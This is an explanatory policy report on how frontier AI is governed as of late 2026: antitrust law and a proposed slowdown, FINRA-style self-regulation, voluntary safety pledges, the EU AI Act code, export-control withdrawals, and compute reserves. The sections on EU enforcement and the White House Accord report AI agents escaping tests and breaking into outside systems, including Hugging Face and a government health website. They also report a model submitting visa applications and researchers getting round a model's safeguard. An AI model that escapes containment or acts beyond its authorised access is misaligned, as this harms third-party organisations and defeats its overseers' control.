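On 18 September 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Six days earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had backed him. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the customers pay for subscriptions to the companies' chatbots and argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less.

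Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own public statements. It cites no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

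The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to do something, since four executives can share an opinion without making a deal. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a complaint against telephone companies that had behaved alike, because the complaint gave too little reason to think they had agreed to do so. But even a weak lawsuit may discourage companies from discussing a slowdown if their lawyers expect a plaintiff to quote whatever the companies say.

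### When the law imposes the duty

If Congress required every frontier developer to stop training at a certain threshold, each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Felstead concludes that the antitrust problem would then largely disappear. A statute would also bind companies that refuse to sign a voluntary agreement. Developers may campaign for such a statute together, because the Supreme Court held in 1961, in a case about railways lobbying against truckers, that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to seek legislation jointly.

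The protection covers only what the statute requires. If the statute required 30 days of testing and the developers agreed to wait 90, the other 60 days would not be protected. Encouragement from officials would not help them much. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that no official could excuse them without authority from Congress.

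The same rule would apply to the accord that several AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that President Trump called it "morally binding". His approval would not protect the signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on release dates.

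A public body can also lose its protection from antitrust law if the industry controls it. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental licensing board. When non-dentists began to offer cheap tooth whitening, the board ordered them to stop. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to the board because no disinterested state official supervised it. A state that gave a panel of AI developers power over model releases would therefore have to supervise the panel's decisions to preserve that protection.

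### How FINRA binds brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit company that lawfully binds its members, more than 3,000 competing American brokerage firms. The Trump administration considered an AI watchdog on the same model in July 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Joining was once optional for brokers. A 1938 law let them form associations with their own rules, and let members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another. A broker that stayed out paid the same prices as the general public, so few could afford to stay out. From 1964, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, directly supervised those that did. Congress ended this option in 1983. With narrow exceptions, a firm must now belong to a registered association before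 it can trade securities for the public, and FINRA is in practice the only one.

FINRA writes the rules, but most of them take effect only if the SEC approves them. The SEC first publishes a proposal for comment, then has up to 240 days to decide. It can also change FINRA's rules itself. By law, the rules must not burden competition more than necessary. Some minor rules apply as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend these within 60 days. An AI law could also let changes to tests apply on filing, subject to suspension, since a new test might be out of date after 240 days.

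Members must hand over documents and answer questions when FINRA investigates them. If its staff bring a charge, the case goes to a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine and to pay customers about $12.6 million. A firm that loses before the panel can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals.

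Most of FINRA's power comes from the law that requires brokers to be members. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA could not sue a firm it had expelled to collect a $1 million fine. Firms that want to stay in business pay their fines anyway, because expulsion would stop them trading with the public. Among Barrett's ten developers, by contrast, a member would have gained from being expelled.

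SEC supervision also protects brokers' organisations from antitrust claims. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone lines to a Texas broker without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision, so antitrust law applied. In 1975 the court allowed the same exchange to fix its members' commissions because the SEC supervised the rates.

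The Constitution may also require such supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a Utah firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. The judges thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body cannot put a company out of business without a government agency having the final say.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could write FINRA's rules and hearing procedures into a private contract. But a developer could refuse to join the group, or resign, and keep selling its models. No agency would approve the group's rules or hear appeals against its decisions, and antitrust law would apply to it in full. FINRA can also expel a member without disturbing the market because it has thousands of them. Even a statute would not immediately give an AI body that advantage, since expelling one of five leading developers would cut off a large share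 of the industry's customers.

### The request for a waiver

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the US government should mediate between the companies or at least allow them to talk, which would require "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI disagreed that the waiver was necessary. Altman said two days later that the company would not wait for an exemption or a new law. Its policy chief then revealed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

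Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, replied on 15 September. He stressed that he was giving a personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. But according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would then let the established companies stop competing with one another.

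Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar objection. He wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies could not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that he also praised Trump for opposing self-regulation. Two weeks later, Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The American Conservative called the plan a cartel, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

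Gomez and Ferguson have a point about the combination. Rules that cost each company $50 million a year would barely affect Google but could ruin a new competitor. Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome, though, because Cohere competes with the companies that asked for the waiver.

Other officials thought the law already allowed enough cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies could make safe products without coordinating and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. This is a good answer for shared tests and warnings about attacks, but it does not help a developer that would slow down only if its rivals did too, which was the problem Amodei wanted to solve.

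### Guidance or an exemption

Lawyers have proposed several alternatives that differ mainly in whom they would stop from suing. A company can already ask the Justice Department to review a plan and state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said in September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. But a business review letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, although a court may find it persuasive. Such a letter would not have prevented the four subscribers' lawsuit.

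In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, and several lawyers want a similar statement for AI. But a statement about sharing warnings would give companies little guidance on whether they could agree to slow AI development.

From 2000 to 2024 the two agencies also had guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with "safety zones" for harmless projects. A project qualified if its members had no more than 20 percent of the market. A research project qualified if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. Felstead wants new guidelines that cover AI safety, but recognizes that the old limits would not help frontier developers. A body that prevented fragmentation by including every leading developer would fail both tests for that reason.

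Congress could do more. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research projects and to organisations that write technical standards. Those that notify the government also owe only actual damages instead of triple damages. The protection for standards organisations does not extend to the companies that take part in them, and the Act does not cover agreements to restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

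A stronger draft, from the Law Reform Institute, would exempt companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent a risk from frontier models. It probably would not protect an agreement to stop training, because that is not an exchange of information or assistance. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes requiring companies that accept a safe harbour to release capable models on a regular schedule for anyone to download. This would help smaller competitors, but the models would be hard to recall if testers later found a danger in them.

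For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts about an exemption and about guidance. Most opposed an exemption, and many said they would welcome guidance. One doubted that an agency may weigh safety against competition at all after the engineers' case. If that expert is right, guidance could reduce the legal risk of joint testing but could not make a joint slowdown lawful.

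Officials had taken few formal steps by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, summed up the eleven weeks since Amodei's essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry into new guidelines in the first half of 2026, and Woodward said in September that his department was considering guidance on AI safety. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but no exemption appears to have become law. Ferguson opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

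On 30 November Amodei argued that only a legal mandate could make every company comply, and suggested the government should be able to block training or releases. A mandate would avoid most of the antitrust problem, but not the objection that the plan would put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb its fixed costs more easily than startups.

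### European competition law

A waiver from the US government would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit technical development. Companies can defend such an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves enough competition. European rules treat joint research favorably for these reasons. An agreement to slow development would be harder to defend, because the companies would have to show that less development now would lead to more progress later.

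In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission might judge an agreement among AI developers to pause more leniently, because they would be holding back a technology they consider dangerous rather than one that would have made their products cleaner.

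European law also imposes some safety duties directly. Felstead observes that the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Each company owes these duties to the public authorities, so it can meet them without promising anything to a rival.

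## What AI evaluation bodies have achieved with and without binding power

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have signed three main sets of safety promises, only one of which is backed by a law. They made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. In 2025 many of them signed a code of practice that helps companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI).

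| | White House commitments (2023) | EU code of practice (2025) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Did not sign | Signed one of three chapters | Signed |
| Mistral (France) | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
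| Alibaba, DeepSeek (China) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Three companies joined every arrangement, while the leading Chinese developers joined none. Meta signed the two American documents, which carry no penalties, and refused the European one. A signature shows only that a company was willing to make a promise. It is harder to find out what each company then had to do and what happened to those that did not do it.

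### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce pledges on safety, security and trust. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said the administration would follow the pledges with an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. Apple and other companies signed later.

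*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the signatories on how far they had kept their commitments after two years. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent.

This does not show that belonging to the Forum made companies behave better, since the Forum selects its members partly for their commitment to safety. The scores also depend on public information, so a company that protected its models carefully but published nothing about it would score badly. Many of the pledges were so vague that it was unclear what would count as keeping them.

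The study's main criticism is that the White House set up no way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done, so nobody in government was responsible for noticing when a signatory had done very little.

### A voluntary code attached to a binding law

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act describes developers' duties in broad terms, so thirteen independent experts drew up a code of practice that sets out how to meet them. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those with the most advanced ones.

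Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with the AI Act. One that declines does not get this legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Only signatories get these benefits, which require very little from the regulator.

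The European Commission lists 21 full signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from Google and OpenAI to small European firms. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

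Companies that refused are still bound by the law. Meta still has to meet the Act's obligations, as Euronews noted when the Commission published the first list of signatories. An outsider in Barrett's model avoids the whole cost of restraint, whereas Meta avoids only what the code requires beyond the Act. Meta also loses a ready-made way to prove that it complies. American banks that stay out of the Federal Reserve have been in a similar position since 1980.

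The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If refusing brings closer scrutiny, signing is not entirely voluntary. But Meta refused and kept operating in Europe. It risked little in the first year because the Commission could not yet punish anyone.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

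The first likely cases concern two companies that signed the code. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that a testing partner had misconfigured these tests, giving Claude access to the real internet instead of only simulated systems. Claude got in mainly through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

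The Commission sent each company two requests for information and had their replies by 24 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It had not fined anyone by early December, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

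These cases could settle whether the AI Act covers what developers do before they release a model. The Act contains exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the Act doesn't cover such research, European law will bind them only on the models they sell, which would leave out the experiments in which these agents escaped.

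Both companies reported these incidents themselves, and rivals that see them investigated as a result may disclose less. Hiding a serious incident would be a further breach of the Act, but that deters only a company that expects the Commission to find out. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that some of the organisations the models broke into never noticed.

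Nobody can yet tell how much difference signing the code makes, because only a case against a company that refused to sign would show whether the Commission treats signatories more leniently. Meta also disclosed a test in which a model reached outside its intended environment, but the reported plans concern only OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Voluntary testing and a forced withdrawal in the United States

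In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. That same month, the government forced a developer to take two models off the market.

Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, researchers at Amazon found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls, which until then had mainly governed physical goods. According to TechCentral, Anthropic had to disable the models overnight for customers worldwide. It restored them on 1 July, after negotiations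 that it said followed no rules or protocol.

Anthropic replied that less capable models from its rivals could do the same thing. If so, the order took one company's products off the market without removing the danger. A shared body would probably have avoided this by giving every developer's model the same test before deciding that one was unusually dangerous.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI limited the initial release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. An October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the United States now licenses AI models in practice.

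The argument is right that developers are under pressure. A company that has seen a rival lose its two best models overnight has a strong reason to share its own models early and to agree when officials ask it to hold back. Participation is legally voluntary, but refusing could do a company serious harm. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the export-control order a standing policy tool that officials could use against any company they found inconvenient.

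A company must obtain a licence before it acts, usually by meeting published criteria, and can normally appeal if it is refused. American developers can release a model without applying for anything, but they have to hope that the government does not object. This is closer to an unpredictable power of recall, and in some ways it is worse for developers than a licence, because meeting a known standard does not protect them.

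The evidence is also limited to one forced withdrawal and one request that a company accepted. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that administration officials would not disclose how the framework works. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many developers have submitted models, or what happens to a model that does badly.

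### The White House Accord

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested the Accord of 29 September to Trump at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then wrote the draft, according to reports collected by Stan (2026) in *'This is a start'*. Trump signed it with Zuckerberg and leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

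The companies promised outside auditors and a board committee, and agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also agreed to make sure that models do not unintentionally hack into other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They do not have to publish what the auditors find.

These promises changed little at first. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, argues that every signatory already had all four layers of control, and that the Accord contains less than the companies had publicly called for earlier in September.

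This may be because the document had to suit Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had publicly opposed new regulation. One or two reluctant players held back some of the Magdeburg groups in the same way. In return, the Accord covers Meta, which the European code does not.

The Accord could bind its signatories more than its wording suggests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. It would be easy to show that a company never hired the auditor it had promised, but much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", since the Accord does not define the word.

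If this theory holds, companies have a reason not to sign the Accord, because signing adds the legal risk of breaking a promise they would not otherwise have made. The European code, by contrast, lowers a signatory's legal risk, because its duties apply to everyone and the code offers a safe way to meet them. The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new frontier developer appeared and ignored the Accord. Nothing in the Accord seems to apply to such a developer.

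The FTC did not need the Accord to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. AI Central reports that the inquiry began weeks before the Accord and concerns how the companies contained and disclosed the incidents with their agents.

The administration has since added some pressure. In October its AI task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it at once. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force acted because a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing technical controls. Minimum standards for those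 controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. No deadline had passed by early December, but in January the public will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor. Most of the 2023 commitments were harder to check.

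### From the Hassabis plan to a Standards Authority

Hassabis's July plan was more ambitious because it would eventually require developers to pass the body's tests before selling a model in the United States. AI companies would fund the body, with backing from the US government. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Start-ups and universities would be exempt. In the voluntary first stage, Hassabis expected companies to take part for the prestige, since being tested would show that their models mattered.

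The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the plan within a day, but their praise did not commit them to anything. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubted that a voluntary stage would achieve much, saying that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". He noted that the international bodies that set banking and anti-money-laundering standards had worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them.

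Wheeler's objection is too sweeping when applied to the tests themselves, since agreeing on a common test is a coordination problem. It is much stronger once a member fails the test and has to decide whether to hold back a product. Hassabis's plan dealt with that situation in its compulsory stage, which needed the government.

The White House drafted an executive order for a body run jointly with industry, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further. This account comes from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's September reporting.

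OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. It could therefore certify the auditors that the Accord's signatories have to hire, although the deadline for hiring them is the end of December.

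Members of the working group disagreed about whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up. The group had not settled how companies would become members. It did not expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, but might later if their models became capable enough. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, points out that no one had set out the authority's enforcement powers either.

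Accounts differ on whether the authority has already launched. The detailed reports from September describe a plan to launch around the turn of the year. The group was then still discussing candidates for chief executive and had not yet approached some of them. As of early December, the authority is therefore best regarded as a proposal with three committed founders.

Those three founders are also the ones that signed everything else. If the authority starts with only them, it will give common tests to companies that already cooperate on safety and do nothing about the others. It could still be useful, because other developers might adopt the tests, or Congress might later make them compulsory.

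### An agency with the power to block models

In June, Amodei had proposed a federal agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with power from Congress to block unsafe models. Both he and Hassabis wanted tests that would keep dangerous models off the market, but Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body to make the decision instead of a public agency.

A public agency would avoid the antitrust problem and depend less on the goodwill of the companies it tests, but Congress would have to create it. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would be no AI equivalent of the agency that approves medicines.

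Critics also fear that an administration might misuse such power. The June withdrawal supports this fear but also weakens it as an argument against an agency, because the administration already had the power and used it without a published standard. A statute could at least require officials to apply the same test to every company and give reasons. Neither plan would remove the government's existing export controls, so a developer that passed every test could still face another order like the one in June.

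Amodei has promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic, which is a partial substitute that needs no legislation. They could learn far more than they would from a month of testing. But they work there at Anthropic's invitation and have no power to stop a training run. Unlike a bank, which cannot ask its government supervisors to leave, a company could end a voluntary programme when the findings became inconvenient. This may be why Amodei also wants governments to require such access.

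Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar weakness. It is one of the most experienced public testers of frontier models, but it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. The parliamentary committee report *Guardrails for growth* highlighted that the institute has no statutory right of access. A developer that stopped cooperating would lose some goodwill but would not break the law.

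On 10 November, Australia announced that it would require frontier developers operating in the country to allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly, and maintain security controls throughout development. The government was dissatisfied with how it had learned that OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website. A new regulator would enforce the requirements with what the government called significant penalties, and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply the expertise. The announcement did not include a draft law, a starting date, or a definition of which models would be covered, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

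The law firm also points out that the government did not say whether it would limit how officials may use the information in an incident report. As in the European cases, companies will report more readily if their reports cannot simply be used as evidence against them. A review published the same day recommended that the government explore such protections.

Because Australia is a small market, a frontier developer could threaten to withdraw its models instead of complying. The European Union is harder to leave. If several middle-sized countries adopted the same tests, developers would find it harder to stay out of all those markets. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI.

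### A short record with large gaps

In early December, the EU's enforcement powers were four months old and the Accord was less than ten weeks old. No shared body is known to have made a developer hold back a model it wanted to release. Anthropic withdrew two models in June because the government ordered it to. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the Accord, but this was its own decision. The voluntary arrangements have produced tests, promises and some disclosure, but no member has yet failed a test and disagreed with the result, which would be a harder case.

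The incidents of 2026 are also weak evidence about which arrangement works best. Most of the agents that broke out belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed all three documents. This could mean that signing does not prevent accidents, or it could reflect that these companies run some of the most capable models, test them heavily and publish what goes wrong. A developer that reports no incidents may not have looked for them.

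Chinese developers are the largest gap in coverage. They have signed none of the three documents, and the Standards Authority's founders are all American. The AI Act is the main exception because it applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, so DeepSeek and Alibaba have the same duties there as Meta. But the Commission can at most fine a company and shut its model out of Europe, which a developer with few European customers could accept.

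Open models make the problem worse because no regulator can recall them once they are published. The Chinese developer Zhipu publishes its models for anyone to download, and its founder, Tang Jie, argues that broad access makes AI safer than technological barriers do. The US government could make Anthropic switch off two models because they ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, but it could not have done this to a model that thousands of people had already copied.

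The two governments have only begun to discuss this. When Xi visited Washington in September, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Trump said a few days later that he had not wanted to do more, because the United States was ahead.

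## Sharing and limiting compute: proposals and first steps

A shared body could give its members extra compute or limit how much they have. Countries join willingly when they expect extra compute. European governments, for example, have bought supercomputers together since 2018. No shared body yet limits how much compute the leading developers may have, because each developer would gain most if only the others accepted a limit.

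### How EuroHPC divides its supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers for researchers, public agencies and companies to use. Its members include the EU, all 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) sets out who pays, who votes and who can use the machines.

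The EU offered up to €3.08 billion, provided the participating countries at least matched it. For each of the most powerful machines, the EU pays up to half of the purchase and running costs. The host country pays the rest, alone or with partners. The EU gets machine time in proportion to its share of the cost, and the countries that paid get the rest.

Suppose a machine costs €400 million over its lifetime, of which the EU pays €200 million, the host €120 million and one partner €80 million. The EU gets half of the machine's time. The host and its partner negotiate over the other half, and if they divide it in proportion to what they paid, the host gets 30 percent of the total and the partner 20 percent.

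A member country that paid nothing towards this machine has no reserved time on it. But its researchers can still apply for time from the EU's half, which is free for successful applicants from the public sector. Its taxpayers have also contributed to that half through the EU budget, which every EU country must pay into. A country outside EuroHPC would lose more, because it would have no seat on the board and could not host a machine.

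The board tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, the EU casts half of the votes as a block, and the countries divide the other half differently depending on the subject.

| Decision | How the countries' votes count | What a proposal needs to pass |
|---|---|---|
| General administration, including access to the EU's machine time | Equally | The EU and at least half of the countries' votes |
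| Plans for new machines and the choice of hosts | By number of EU countries and population | The EU and 55% of EU countries, with 65% of their population |
| The supplier of a machine, and its later sale or scrapping | By what each country contributed to that machine | 75% of all votes |

In the example, the EU has 50 percent of the votes on choosing a supplier, the host 30 percent and the partner 20 percent. The EU needs the host's votes to decide, but not the partner's. On access to the EU's half of the machine's time, however, a country that paid nothing for it has as many votes as the host. The Eurosystem similarly uses equal votes on interest rates and weighted votes on its members' capital.

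CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member country one vote even though richer countries pay more. Its members have less to divide because physicists from many countries work on the same experiments.

EuroHPC needs little power over its members. Its board can expel a member that does not meet its obligations, and any member can leave on six months' notice, though it must still meet any commitments EuroHPC had already approved. A country that hosts one of the larger supercomputers must normally wait five years before bidding for another, which stops a few countries from hosting them all.

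The EU amended these rules in January 2026 so it could invest in AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres. According to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), the EU will own a share of the gigafactories' computing time and pass it on to European start-ups. While negotiating the amendment, the Council of the European Union adjusted countries' voting rights for the gigafactories and tightened the safeguards on participants from countries outside EuroHPC.

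Sharing compute doesn't limit how much anyone uses, because a member that wants more can buy it elsewhere. The largest AI companies already own far more than they could expect to get from a public facility, so they would have little reason to accept a cap on their training in return for time on a shared machine. A body that shares compute may therefore attract universities, start-ups and smaller countries without gaining any influence over the companies that a limit is meant for.

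### A reserve that releases chips every six months

The simplest way to limit compute would be a legal quota on annual production of AI chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this would raise prices for everyone, including buyers who can already barely afford compute. It would also discourage manufacturers from building new factories, which take years to complete, so governments could not quickly get more chips if they later wanted them.

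Their alternative is a compute reserve, in which a government or group of governments would buy most or all of the advanced chips at the market price, then resell them or rent out time on them. Manufacturers could still sell everything they made and would keep expanding. The reserve would control how fast chips reached developers, much as a central bank influences how fast money reaches borrowers. It could slow the growth of developers' compute but not reduce it, because they would keep the chips they already had.

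The reserve might review the evidence every six months. In one illustration, it concludes that AI is advancing somewhat too quickly for society to adapt. It therefore delivers half of every order from the past six months, buys the other half itself and holds those chips for at least another six months. It could also tell developers what safety targets they should meet before the next review.

A developer that ordered 100,000 chips would receive 50,000, and the reserve would hold the other 50,000. The reserve's next step matters more than this initial cut. Suppose the developer orders another 100,000 chips in the next six months. If the reserve releases the 50,000 it held and half of the new order, the developer receives 100,000 chips in that period. It remains 50,000 chips behind where it would have been without the reserve, but its supply grows just as fast.

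| Time since the start | Chips ordered | Delivered if the reserve holds chips for only six months | Delivered if the reserve keeps them | Chips in the reserve if it keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 year | 200,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 18 months | 300,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 2 years | 400,000 | 350,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

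To halve the developer's growth for two years, the reserve has to end up holding 200,000 chips that the developer still wants. At $40,000 per chip, the reserve would have $8 billion tied up because of one customer, and the chips would lose value as manufacturers released better ones. A central bank has neither problem when it keeps money tight.

Sastry and colleagues suggest recovering some of the cost by renting out the stored chips for graphics rendering or less risky AI projects. The reserve would have to check how its tenants used the chips, and it might struggle to find enough harmless work for a very large stock. Its purchases would also probably push up chip prices, although such a large buyer might be able to bargain them down.

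Delivering the same share of every order would also favour established companies. Suppose one developer has 1,000,000 chips, another has 50,000, and each orders 100,000 more. The larger developer would end up with about 7 times as many chips as the smaller one if both received their full orders, but 10.5 times as many if both received half. Small developers would ask for special treatment, and large ones would object to having their own orders cut further to provide it.

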